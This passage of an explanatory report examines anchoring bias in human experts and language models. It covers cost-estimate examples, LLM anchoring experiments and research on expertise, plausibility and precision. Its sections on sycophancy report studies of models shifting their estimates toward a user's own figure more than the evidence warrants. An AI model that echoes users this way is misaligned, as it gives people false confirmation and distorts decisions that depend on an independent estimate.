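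That would still not show whether 0.4 was the right weight. To find out, the researchers would need to calculate the benchmark weight from images with known answers, ideally separately for familiar and unfamiliar tissue.

### Language models and numbers in the prompt

The program in the pathology experiment calculated its estimate from the image alone, so the pathologist's opinion could not affect it. A language model's answer depends on everything the user types. An engineer might write that her team expects a bridge to cost about 400 million and ask whether that seems right. If the model's answer moves toward 400 million, it partly repeats the estimate she gave it.

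Several experiments have tested whether numbers in a prompt shift a model's estimates. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put 100 questions to 11 models. On 60 of them, each model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than a given number, such as 2,500 for the number of fjords in Norway. On the other 40, the prompt included an irrelevant statement, for example that a slot machine had stopped on 114. The researchers repeated each question 100 times per condition and counted it as anchored if the shift was statistically significant and large.

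By this test, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22 percent for a large version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering to about 61 percent for a very small Qwen2.5 model. The researchers chose questions whose answers the models were unlikely to have learned and that could bring out the effect, so these shares do not measure how often anchoring occurs in ordinary use. The researchers also ignored the direction of the shift, so a model that moved away from the anchor could count as anchored.

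*Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o after high and low hints. The answers were higher after the high hint in 151 of 162 comparisons. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) tested six small, older models and found a median shift of about 7 percentage points, with occasional reversals. The wheel-of-fortune experiment shifted people's estimates by 20 points, but the questions and methods were too different for a fair comparison.

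*Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* (2025) asked five models to set the launch price of a smartwatch, running each model 20 times with a high anchor and 20 times with a low one. The prices from GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 differed slightly between the two anchors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and Sonar each gave the same price in all 40 runs. Those three may resist anchors in general, or the description of the watch may have made one price obvious.

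### Newer models

All of those models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models answered 50 factual questions after seeing a number that was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. In one version of the test, the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator.

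GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved only a little toward these random numbers, and for Sonnet the effect was not statistically significant. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, followed them almost completely, and its estimates were more than twice as high after the high number as after the low one. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the difference was about 3 percent and not statistically significant.

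Anchoring effects in the strongest models may be small partly because these models could already answer the questions. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol could answer so many of them that Jhang did not treat its anchoring results as a formal test. Small effects on questions with known answers, such as the height of a mountain, may not carry over to forecasts such as the final cost of an unbuilt bridge, which no model can look up.

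In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text, on a version of the German dice experiment. The prompt described a shoplifting case, for which no correct sentence can be looked up, and mentioned the sum of two dice. Raising the sum from 3 to 9 lengthened Jev's average sentence from 6.25 to 6.55 months. In the German experiment, the junior lawyers' sentences had risen from 5.28 to 7.81 months, more than eight times as much.

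Differences in design may explain part of that gap. The lawyers wrote the dice result down as the prosecutor's demand, whereas Jev's prompt mentioned it only in passing. Jev also had to choose from a scale of 3 to 9 months, which left less room for a large shift.

The table compares anchoring indices from these experiments. The definitions differ slightly, so only large differences mean much.

| Model | Source | Kind of number | Index |
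|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Huang and colleagues | Higher-or-lower question | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | Huang and colleagues | Higher-or-lower question | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Huang and colleagues | Higher-or-lower question | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* | Anchor in a pricing task | 0.13 |
| GPT-4.5 | *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* | Anchor in a pricing task | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | Jhang | Random number | 0.95 |
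| gpt-oss-120b | Jhang | Random number | 0.04 |
| Jev | Imperatrice and colleagues | Sum of two dice | 0.05 |

GPT-4o appears twice with quite different values, so a single index cannot describe how susceptible a model is. Susceptibility also depends on the question, perhaps partly because models are more certain of some answers than others. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested six Llama and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before adding an irrelevant number, they measured how strongly each model favoured one of nine possible answers. Models shifted less when they strongly favoured one answer, whether or not it was correct. High numbers also had more effect than low ones.

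If larger models behave the same way, an engineer's guess will shift a model's estimate most when the model is very uncertain about the bridge's cost. The engineer is likely to be unsure in the same cases, and so has the most to gain from an independent estimate.

Changing the prompt has not reliably reduced anchoring in models. Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully, and the share of anchored questions rose slightly in both. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, which cut Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

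### When the number is the user's own

None of those experiments presented the number as the user's own estimate. Doing so could make a difference, because language models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users more than the evidence warrants. Some agreement is reasonable, since an engineer's guess of 400 million is evidence about the cost of her bridge.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate a model's response to any person's opinion from its response to the user's. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, in three versions of the same prompt. The first gave no opinion, the second said that a named person believed the outcome would occur, and the third said that the user believed it. The second version shows how a model responds to anyone's opinion, and any further shift in the third comes from the opinion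 being the user's.

The average total shift would move a model that gave a probability of 50 percent without an opinion to about 54 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 60 percent for GPT-4o mini and 76 percent for the smallest Llama model. About four fifths of GPT-4o mini's shift occurred when the opinion came from someone else. Nearly all of the smallest Llama model's shift occurred only when the opinion was the user's.

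Atwell and colleagues also checked the models' answers against Bayes' rule, using each model's own stated probabilities. Sycophancy made the answers less consistent when a model had reacted too strongly to the evidence. When it had reacted too weakly, agreeing with the user often brought it closer to the right answer by accident.

Two other papers suggest that models can give human opinions considerable weight. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models lowered their confidence more than an ideal Bayesian reasoner would when advice contradicted them. People usually give advice too little weight. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to answers attributed to human experts than to answers attributed to other language models. An engineer who mentions her profession when she shares her estimate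 may therefore get back a number closer to her own, although both papers tested choices between answers, not numerical estimates.

### How an expert's guess can come back to her

Suppose an AI would estimate 700 million for a bridge if the engineer gave it no figure. She tells it that her own guess is 400 million, and its answer moves 30 percent of the way toward her guess:

AI's answer = 700 − 0.3 × (700 − 400) = 610

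She then gives that answer a weight of 0.4, close to the average of 0.41 that Liu and Sinchaisri found for a personal AI assistant:

final estimate = 400 + 0.4 × (610 − 400) = 484

If she had kept her guess to herself, the AI would have answered 700 million and she would have ended at 520 million. The AI's original estimate now has a weight of 84 ÷ 300, or 0.28, although she believes she has given the AI a weight of 0.4. The 30 percent is an assumption, and the table shows how the result changes with other values.

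| How far the AI moves toward her guess | AI's answer | Her final estimate | Real weight on the AI's original estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 520 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 685 | 514 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 610 | 484 | 0.28 |
| 95% | 415 | 406 | 0.02 |

Whether 484 million is a better estimate than 520 million depends on the bridge's final cost. But experts often give good advice too little weight already, and this reduces that weight further.

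The AI may even have been right to move its estimate toward hers. If her guess deserved a weight of 0.3, then 610 million was the best combination of the two estimates, and she should have accepted it. Instead, she averaged it with her guess again, which gave her guess a total weight of 0.72. The radiologists in the study by Agarwal and colleagues made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

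She also sees more agreement than there is. The two original estimates were 300 million apart, but she sees a gap of only 210 million. Suppose she knows that her estimates and the AI's are each typically off by 150 million. If their errors were independent, a gap of at least 210 million would occur about one time in three, so the gap she sees would not worry her. A gap of at least 300 million would occur only about one time in six, so seeing it might have prompted her to ask whether either estimate had left something out, such as the condition of the riverbed.

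The apparent agreement may also make the engineer more confident. In the pathology experiment, the experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale with the AI's help. Some of that increase may have been justified because the program had reached its figure independently, but the engineer would have less reason to become more confident.

A longer conversation can make the disagreement almost disappear without adding any information about the bridge. Suppose she reports each new estimate to the AI, which again moves its answer 30 percent of the way toward hers, and she again moves 40 percent of the way toward its answer. After three exchanges the two estimates are about 22 million apart, and if the exchanges continue they will converge at about 545 million.

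A number from a third source can have a similar effect. In the forecasting tests in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), the prompts included prices from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a probability. Most models' forecasts stayed close to those prices. Good forecasters would often agree with a good market anyway, so this does not show how much the prices influenced the models. Still, if an analyst and a model have both seen a market price of 60 percent, the model's forecast of 62 percent may not be independent confirmation.

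## Whether expertise protects against the pull

An engineer who has priced forty bridges has better grounds for rejecting an AI estimate of 700 million than a newly appointed transport minister does. Psychologists long doubted that such expertise did much to reduce anchoring. Loschelder et al. summarized the literature as suggesting that amateurs and experts were equally susceptible, and the evidence included the studies of Tucson estate agents and German judges. Some newer experiments suggest that experts are less susceptible.

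Much of the disagreement comes from how studies define "expert". Some go by job title and compare judges with members of the public. Others count years of service, and a few look at domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the quantity being estimated. These definitions often classify the same person differently. A judge with 20 years on the bench, for example, may never have set damages for a lost hand. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, a field experiment on price decisions, similarly distinguishes general negotiating experience from knowledge of what particular goods cost.

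### Property professionals and a flat with no address

Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The anchoring effect in real estate decisions*, asked 170 Polish valuers, brokers, property managers and academics to price a flat from a short description. The description ended with a proposed price of 139,000 zloty in one version and 295,000 in the other. Five specialists had already priced the flat without seeing a proposed price, averaging 217,000 with a standard deviation of about 13,000. The researchers set the anchors six standard deviations either side of that average.

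The average valuation was 195,882 zloty after the low price and 267,508 after the high one. The anchoring index was 0.46, close to what Northcraft and Neale found in Tucson. About three quarters of the low-price group valued the flat below 219,000 zloty, and about the same share of the high-price group valued it above 224,000.

Kazak and colleagues report that the effect appeared in every professional group, regardless of education or experience. This is good evidence that working in property does not make someone immune, but much weaker evidence about years of experience, because the researchers correlated experience with a valuation error that counted overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. If two newcomers, one for each anchor, missed by −40,000 and +40,000, and two veterans missed by −10,000 and +10,000, the average error would be zero in both pairs. The correlation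 would then show no effect of experience, even though the newcomers' errors were four times as large. The researchers did find that errors varied more among people with up to five years' experience, but either stronger anchoring or ordinary lack of skill could explain that.

Domain knowledge could hardly help, because Kazak and colleagues withheld the flat's location so that nobody could draw on familiarity with a particular market. Such familiarity is much of what a good local valuer knows. As in Tucson, some of the movement toward the price may also have been sensible.

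In a Swedish experiment, Palm and Bengtsson (2026, *Anchor effects in appraisals*) put a low or high anchor into final examinations in property valuation at two universities, where students had to appraise a property from the sale prices of comparable ones. The anchor had a significant effect on students with a social science background but not on engineering students. Palm and Bengtsson attribute this to the engineers' training in working from models. That is plausible, since a fixed method for getting from the data to a figure leaves less room for an outside number. But a significant effect in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, because the same pattern can arise when one group has fewer students.

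### Lawyers in good and bad moods

Englich and Soder (2009), in *Moody experts*, reused the shoplifting case from the dice experiments with 163 participants. Some were junior lawyers who had recently graduated and had their first experience as judges in court. The others were students of subjects other than law. Before passing sentence, participants spent about ten minutes describing a happy or sad event from their own lives. They then saw the prosecutor demand three or nine months on probation, after which the defence always requested one month. The table gives their average sentences in months.

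| Participants | Mood | Demand of 3 months | Demand of 9 months | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | Happy | 5.42 | 8.60 | 0.53 |
| Junior lawyers | Sad | 4.85 | 7.44 | 0.43 |
| Other students | Happy | 5.02 | 5.28 | 0.04 |
| Other students | Sad | 3.07 | 6.19 | 0.52 |

The prosecutor's number affected the lawyers in either mood, but affected the other students only when they were sad. Englich and Soder had predicted this from the selective recall theory. They reasoned that sad people think more thoroughly and so recall more facts that fit the anchor, while experts think about their own subject in much the same way whatever their mood. If so, legal training kept mood from changing how the lawyers responded to the number, but did not make them less susceptible to it.

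The mood finding is fragile because it only just reached statistical significance and the theory behind it has held up poorly since. The comparison averaged over both moods matters more here. The index was 0.48 for the lawyers and 0.28 for the other students, a difference that was not statistically significant. The lawyers were surer of their sentences, though, rating their certainty at 6.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.8 for the students.

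These lawyers had the job title but not years of experience. They may not have had much domain knowledge either, since people can't learn from a degree and a penal code whether a twelfth shoplifting offence deserves five months or eight.

In a second study, 120 students in Cologne estimated either the height of the Brandenburg Gate or a more familiar figure, the average rent of a student apartment. Mood again made a difference only on the unfamiliar question. The anchor also moved the rent estimates, so knowing something about the quantity did not remove the anchoring effect.

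### Pooled studies that disagree

Small experiments like these can easily miss a moderate difference between experts and other people. Pooling them should make such a difference easier to detect, but three meta-analyses disagree on its direction. Orr and Guthrie compared experienced and novice negotiators. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 legal studies covering 8,549 participants. Townson's *The Anchoring Effect* (2019) gathered 84 results from law and other fields.

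| Meta-analysis | Measure | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orr and Guthrie, negotiation | Correlation | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Bystranowski and colleagues, anchor against no anchor | d | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Bystranowski and colleagues, high against low anchor | d | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Townson, all fields | Correlation | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Townson, law only | Correlation | 0.44 | 0.36 |

The negotiation result is weaker than it looks. Orr and Guthrie list only two groups as experienced. The correlation between the first number and the outcome was 0.78 for 29 mid-level managers and 0.39 for 60 car mechanics and dealers. The average weighted by group size is about 0.52, which is no lower than the figure for novices, so the 0.37 reported for experienced negotiators may be a mistake. Both groups are small, but the people who knew about cars were much less affected than the managers. Orr and Guthrie had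 also planned a middle category for law and business students taking a negotiation course, but dropped it because they could not distinguish those students' results from the novices'.

Bystranowski and colleagues found a smaller effect among legal professionals than among laypeople in both kinds of experiment, but neither difference was statistically significant, and they regard their evidence on expertise as preliminary. The d in the table works like Hedges' g.

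Their category of professionals includes judges, attorneys, arbitrators, judicial trainees and 244 law students, so it cannot separate the effect of a job title from that of years of service. Few of the studies tested lawyers and laypeople on the same case, and the type of anchor also affected the results. In experiments with a control group, a plaintiff's claim for damages had an average effect of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for all anchors. If mock jurors saw such claims more often than judges did, they would seem more susceptible for that reason alone. The overall averages are probably too high. After a correction for publication bias, the average for all anchors falls from 0.58 to 0.40, and the average for high against low anchors falls from 0.91 to 0.62.

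Townson points out that Orr and Guthrie's difference could be sampling error, then reports a significant difference in the opposite direction, with experts more anchored than amateurs. That finding also has problems. The expert studies averaged about 54 participants and the amateur studies about 131, and small published studies tend to overstate effects. A single study of 191 people, with a correlation of 0.73, includes about a quarter of the experts. Without it, the experts' average would be about 0.43, not far above the amateurs' 0.38. One of the eight groups of legal experts is made up of the Cologne students who estimated rents. Removing them barely changes the legal average, but their inclusion shows how loosely researchers have applied the label "expert".

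The pooled studies suggest that job title makes little difference to how strongly an AI estimate anchors a person's judgment. They don't show whether domain knowledge makes a difference, because almost none of them measured it.

### How knowledge limits the movement

Mayer and Rebholz, in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, tested the effect of knowledge directly by training some participants, but not others, on a perceptual estimation task before showing anchors. They ran two preregistered experiments with 567 participants in all. In both, the trained participants' estimates moved less toward the anchors than the untrained participants' did. More extreme anchors had stronger effects, while the relevance of the anchor made no clear difference.

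This avoids a problem with comparing judges and students, who differ in age, confidence and much else. It still differs considerably from estimating in a budget office, because people can learn a perceptual task quickly, whereas an engineer may wait ten years to find out what her bridge cost.

*Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* finds the results mostly consistent with insufficient adjustment, if people stop at the edge of the range they find plausible. When both anchors lie outside that range, the anchoring index follows directly:

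anchoring index = width of the plausible range ÷ gap between the anchors

Suppose one engineer has recent contracts for similar bridges and believes the cost must be between 380 and 420 million. She would adjust a starting estimate of 200 million up to 380 million and one of 800 million down to 420 million, so her anchoring index is 40 ÷ 600, or 0.07. A colleague with the same title and years of service has worked mostly on tunnels and finds anything from 250 to 650 million plausible, so his index is 400 ÷ 600, or 0.67.

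The rule is too simple, since plausible anchors also move people, and Röseler and colleagues failed to confirm that people adjust steadily over time. The results of the training experiments also fit scale distortion. But Lee and Morewedge's noise explanation leads to the same prediction about knowledge, so that prediction does not depend on this account being right.

The rents in Cologne show how this kind of protection can be hidden in a study's results. Englich and Soder set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of other students' guesses, which gave 10 and 50 metres for the Brandenburg Gate but only 200 and 300 euros for the rent. The anchoring indices were fairly similar, at about 0.41 for the Gate and 0.33 for the rent. However, the average rent estimate was only 14 percent higher after the high anchor than after the low one, compared with 76 percent for the Gate.

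The students knew enough about rent to guess within a narrow range, so the anchors were also close together. When researchers base the anchors on what a group already finds plausible, knowledge shrinks both parts of the index, and a knowledgeable group can look almost as susceptible as an ignorant one. The size of an AI system's error does not depend on what the reader knows, so an estimate that is 75 percent too high is equally wrong for a bridge engineer and a minister.

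Other evidence fits the same explanation, though none of it is decisive. In Orr and Guthrie's negotiation studies, the correlation between the first number and the outcome was 0.54 when negotiators had little other information, 0.47 when they had a second relevant figure, such as their best alternative to a deal, and 0.38 when they also knew something about the other side's position, such as its costs. In Maryland, mistaken sentencing recommendations had no detectable influence on judges in property crimes, which they saw constantly. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, participants who felt they knew more moved less toward the anchor. *50 Years of Anchoring* also listed knowledge among the factors that weaken the effect, although the abstract of the published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, does not.

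People can know a case in detail without knowing much about the quantity they are estimating. A judge who reads a hundred pages about an accident may learn exactly what happened but not how much courts usually award for such injuries. In the legal experiments with a control group, the average anchoring effect was 0.43 when participants read a long case file and 0.55 when they read a short summary. In the experiments that compared high and low anchors, the length of the file made almost no difference.

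### Senior officials outside their field

People usually reach senior posts through long service in one area and then make decisions about many others. Suppose an official with 25 years in health and pensions has to approve the budget for a bridge that will really cost about 400 million, and an AI system estimates 700 million. An engineer who has worked on recent bridge contracts would see that the estimate is far above anything comparable and look for the mistake. The official would have believed any figure between 250 and 800 million, so 700 million seems reasonable to her. Her seniority does not narrow that range, which leaves her in much the same position as a member of the public on this question.

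The official's ignorance is also a good reason for her to rely on the AI. If her own guesses are typically wrong by 80 million and the AI's by 20 million, with independent errors, the benchmark weight on the AI's estimate is 6,400 ÷ 6,800, or 0.94. For an engineer whose typical error is 10 million, it is only 0.2. The engineer should therefore move less than the official, and part of what looks like resistance to anchoring among knowledgeable people may be correct weighting. The official should usually follow the AI closely, but she cannot recognise when she should not.

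Seniority may also lead to the opposite mistake, discounting good advice. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals discounted advice even on some questions unrelated to security, such as Tesla's deliveries and a man's weight. The professionals had committed to their own figures before seeing the advice. An official who has already named a figure in a meeting might defend it against a better estimate from an AI system, but if she saw the AI's estimate first, she might drift toward it even if it was bad.

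Her confidence would not help anyone tell these cases apart. An organisation choosing someone to review an AI estimate would do better to ask how many quantities of that kind each candidate has estimated and later compared with the outcome. The person with the most such experience will often be several grades below the official who signs the budget.

### Why tests cannot pick out resistant people

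An organization could test its staff for susceptibility to anchoring and give the important estimates to those who resist it. A typical test would ask several unrelated questions, each with an anchor, and score how far each answer stayed from the anchor. The score would be useful only if people who resist the anchor on one question tend to resist it on others.

Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, tested whether people's susceptibility to anchoring can be measured reliably, using data from 41 studies and 9,825 participants. They calculated up to four kinds of score for each study and measured how strongly people's scores on different questions correlated. The average correlation was 0.126. Researchers usually want at least 0.3, and only 33 of the 146 results exceeded that.

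A standard formula turns this figure into the reliability of a whole test, meaning the correlation to expect between two versions of it that use different questions:

reliability = number of questions × average correlation ÷ (1 + (number of questions − 1) × average correlation)

For six questions, the median number in these studies, the reliability is 0.756 ÷ 1.63, or 0.46. Many of the people who scored as most resistant on one version of the test would not do so on the other. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 28 questions. Even then, the test would predict a person's average susceptibility over many questions, while an organisation needs to know about the next estimate. A six-question score would correlate at only about 0.24 with susceptibility on one new question, accounting for roughly 6 percent of the differences between people.

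Even the few reliable scores may not have measured susceptibility, because Röseler and colleagues found that they mostly correlated with a general tendency to give large numbers. The highest correlation, 0.93, came from an experiment in which people said what they would pay for three hotels after seeing the same anchor, and those answers would probably resemble one another anyway. Personality tests are no substitute, since meta-analyses and replication attempts suggest that intelligence, self-control and the main personality traits have, on average, no relationship with susceptibility.

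The low correlations could mean that people hardly differ in susceptibility, or that the tests are too crude to detect the differences. They would also be low if resistance depends mainly on domain knowledge. Someone who knows about rivers but not cars would resist the anchor on a question about rivers and follow it on a question about cars, so a single score could not describe her susceptibility.

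A person's weight of advice, by contrast, is fairly consistent from one question to another. But it measures how much people prefer their own first figure to someone else's, not how well they resist an anchor. A ministry that selected analysts with low weights would get people who keep to their own estimates whether the AI is right or wrong.

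## Whether implausible numbers pull less and precise ones pull more

Even if an organisation cannot identify people who resist anchors, it can try to learn which numbers are hardest to resist. An engineer who expects a bridge to cost 400 million will probably suspect a misplaced zero if an AI system estimates 7 billion. She has much less reason to look for a mistake if the estimate is 520 million.

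Extremity is how far a number lies from the answers the expert would otherwise find reasonable. Two equally accurate models might return 500 million and 900 million for the same bridge, and the second figure is more extreme. Diagnosticity is how much she can learn about the cost from the number. She can learn a lot from an estimate of 700 million if the model was trained on thousands of bridge contracts, but almost nothing if it was trained on none. Precision is how finely the number is stated. The same model could display the same estimate as 700 million or as 700,214,365.

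These three can vary independently, but at work they are often linked. A very surprising estimate is a sign that the model may have gone wrong, and a long string of digits can make an estimate look carefully measured when it wasn't.

### Absurd anchors

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, tested implausible anchors. They asked some students in Würzburg whether Gandhi's age was above or below 140, and others whether it was above or below 9, after telling them that the numbers were random. The students then estimated his age. Their estimates averaged 66.7 after the high number and 50.1 after the low one.

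In the experiment, 67 students answered eight such questions, some with plausible anchors and some with absurd ones. Across all the questions, estimates differed by 0.17 standard deviations between high and low plausible anchors, and by 0.42 between high and low absurd anchors. This difference just missed statistical significance, so the safe reading is that absurd anchors moved people at least as much as plausible ones.

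The table gives the difference between the average estimates after high and low anchors, and the anchoring index that follows from it.

| Question | Difference, plausible anchors | Index | Difference, absurd anchors | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic winter temperature (°C) | 19.5 | 0.75 | 22.6 | 0.09 |
| Length of a whale (m) | 31.0 | 1.11 | 121.2 | 0.13 |
| Altitude of Ulm (m) | 42.8 | 0.25 | 68.1 | 0.01 |
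| Aristotle's year of birth | 64.8 | 0.24 | 1,010.9 | 0.04 |
| Length of the Elbe (km) | 31.0 | 0.09 | 9,839.9 | 0.22 |
| Leonardo's year of birth | 133.3 | 0.43 | −178.2 | −0.08 |
| Einstein's first visit to the US (year) | −10.1 | −0.30 | 6.1 | 0.01 |
| Gandhi's age | −31.7 | −2.11 | 16.6 | 0.13 |

On the first four questions, the absurd anchors moved the estimates further apart, but the index fell sharply because the anchors were much further apart too. The Elbe is an exception. After the anchor of 45,000 kilometres, the average estimate was over 10,000 kilometres, longer than any river on Earth, so a few students probably stayed very close to the anchor. No single row is very reliable, because each average comes from about 17 students and each of the last three questions has at least one difference in the wrong direction.

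The students seem to have recognised the absurd numbers as absurd, but the numbers still shifted their estimates. They judged whether the true value was higher or lower slightly faster than they did with plausible numbers, then took about 50% longer to produce their own estimates. Strack and Mussweiler read these times as support for selective recall, a theory that has since fared badly.

### Moving further but covering less of the distance

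Chapman and Johnson reported in 1994, in *The limits of anchoring*, that implausibly extreme anchors had a proportionally smaller effect. Their participants valued lotteries, and anchors close to a lottery's expected value (its average payout over many plays) moved their valuations a larger share of the distance to the anchor. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* and Mayer and Rebholz both report that more extreme anchors have stronger effects. The table uses invented responses from the engineer who expects 400 million to show how both findings can be true. Its first three columns are in millions.

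| AI estimate | Her final estimate | Distance moved | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 700 | 520 | 120 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 640 | 240 | 0.15 |
| 7,000 | 730 | 330 | 0.05 |

A researcher who measured how far the expert moved toward the AI's estimate, as a share of the gap between that estimate and her own, would conclude that extreme estimates hardly affect her. But the worst AI estimate still added 330 million to her figure, which her budget committee would notice.

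The share can fall without her becoming more sceptical. Suppose she starts from the AI's figure and adjusts down to 650 million, the highest cost she finds plausible. She ends 250 million above her own figure whether the AI's estimate was 2 billion or 7 billion, but the share falls from 0.16 to 0.04.

People may also adjust too little because a large adjustment feels extreme. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports seven studies with 5,279 participants, in which irrelevant cues changed how large an adjustment seemed. In one study, people were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum allowed was 6 than when it was 15. Some AI tools let users override an estimate only within set limits. If the finding applies to these tools, an engineer whose software lets her cut an estimate by at most 100 million may hesitate to cut it by that much, even when she thinks that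 cut is right.

### How a careful judge would treat a surprising estimate

The benchmark weight from the simple formula stays the same however far the AI's estimate is from the expert's. This is right only if the AI's errors always come from the same bell curve. Real systems are usually close but occasionally badly wrong, so a large gap is evidence that the AI has failed badly.

Suppose the engineer's own typical error is 50 million. The AI's typical error is 20 million on 95 percent of bridges and 300 million on the other 5 percent, and she cannot tell beforehand which kind of bridge she has. Assume again that neither estimate is biased and that the errors are independent. She can then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from the gap between the two estimates, the chance that the AI has failed badly, and from that the best weight to give its estimate.

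| Gap between her estimate and the AI's | Chance of a bad failure | Best weight on the AI | Distance she should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 5% | 0.82 | 82 million |
| 200 million | 88% | 0.13 | 25 million |
| 300 million | Almost 100% | 0.03 | 8 million |

She should move fewer millions toward the AI's estimate the further it is from her own. In most of the anchoring experiments, people moved more as the distance grew. Moving a smaller share of the distance is the right kind of response to an extreme estimate, but that share has to fall faster than the distance grows, and on the evidence from absurd anchors it often does not.

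The calculation depends on the expert's estimate of her own typical error, which may be wrong. If she thinks she is typically off by 50 million but is really off by 150 million, a gap of 200 million may be her mistake. An overconfident expert who followed this rule would reject good estimates because they surprised her.

### Relevant and irrelevant numbers

In two studies of sentencing decisions, Glöckner and Englich (2015, *When Relevance Matters*) found that high anchors moved sentences more when they were relevant, meaning they carried some valid information about the right answer, than when they clearly carried none. This challenged psychologists' earlier view that an anchor's relevance made no difference to its effect. Relevance made no such difference for low anchors, which only the second study used.

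That gives some support to the view that experts respond to information, though only half of the pattern held. It doesn't show whether the participants gave the relevant anchors the right weight. The metastudy also gives the view some support, though Mayer and Rebholz's results on relevance were inconclusive.

Prices show a similar pattern. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, found that the number people saw correlated more strongly with the price they named when the number was not random. However, the studies with random numbers may have differed in other ways. The finding also may not carry over to cost estimates, which have a right answer, unlike the amount someone is willing to pay for a box of chocolates.

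An anchor can also have less effect when it refers to a different dimension or scale from the estimate. In another of Strack and Mussweiler's experiments, students considered whether the height or width of the Brandenburg Gate was more or less than 150 metres or 25 metres. Estimates of the same dimension averaged 82.5 metres after the high anchor and 30 metres after the low one. Estimates of the other dimension averaged 45 and 32.3 metres. Only 32 students took part, and half of them answered about Cologne Cathedral, but the cathedral results had the same pattern. In Chapman and Johnson's lottery experiments, anchoring disappeared when the anchor and the answer used different scales.

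Those students knew that the question had changed, but an engineer may not know that an AI system's "cost" covers construction alone, while her budget must also cover land and design. Both figures are in millions and have the same label, so nothing would prompt her to discount the AI's.

People can respond only to how informative they think an estimate is, and telling them how accurate it is does not always change their response. The general practitioners who read about the cancer calculator's accuracy moved no further toward its estimates than those who did not.

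### Precise prices

Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) report in *The too-much precision effect* that all 49 studies of anchor precision published by March 2016 found a stronger effect for more precise anchors. They argue that this pattern does not hold for experts.

In one experiment, 223 German estate agents, who averaged 17 years in the business, and 230 people from other occupations saw a house listing. The asking price was 980,000 euros or a nearby, more precise figure, the most precise being 978,781.63 and 981,218.37. No price was more than about 1,200 euros from 980,000, so all were almost equally extreme. The table shows the highest price each group would pay, in euros, calculated from the curves that best fitted their answers.

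| Precise digits in the asking price | Other occupations | Estate agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 602,000 | 641,000 |
| 5 | 691,000 | 724,000 |
| 8 | 779,000 | 616,000 |

The amateurs would pay more with each extra precise digit in the price. The amount the agents would pay peaked at about five precise digits, then fell below where it had started. Jewellers who priced a diamond necklace and estate agents who priced a chemical plant showed the same rise and fall. The estate agents would pay 19.6 million euros after seeing a price of 26,000,000, 22.0 million after 25,750,000, and 19.9 million after 25,748,637. These prices had no cents, so the cents in the earlier prices did not cause the fall.

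Loschelder and colleagues attribute this to what experienced negotiators infer about the seller from the digits. These negotiators know that nobody prices a house to the cent, and they rated sellers who did so as less competent. To test the explanation, the researchers asked car salespeople to respond to an offer of about 28,000 euros. The salespeople would pay 23,931 euros when the price was moderately precise, but only 20,929 when it was given to the cent. That second figure rose to 23,350 if the seller added that he had corrected an expert's appraisal for inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use.

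The evidence is less solid than five experiments with 1,320 people might suggest. In both the house and the necklace experiments, the difference in how the two groups' curves bent fell just short of significance. Frech, Loschelder and Friese later ran a preregistered experiment, reported in *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, and again found that too much precision backfired with experts, inside and outside their own field. But two of the three researchers also worked on the original research, so an independent team has yet to confirm the result.

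The general rule that precise numbers pull more looks even weaker. All 49 of those studies found an effect, but even if the effect were real and each study had an 80 percent chance of detecting it, that would happen only about once in 56,000 times. Null results have therefore probably gone unpublished. The preregistered metastudy found little or no effect of precision.

It is unknown whether excess digits in an AI estimate would make experts distrust it. A buyer can take a price of 978,781.63 as a sign that the seller is an amateur, but an engineer has little reason to read anything into the digits of a software estimate, because software prints as many as its programmers allow. Language models also tend to give reasons for their figures, and in the car experiment a short list of reasons was enough to restore the price's influence. An organisation should not count on excess precision to make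 its experts suspicious.

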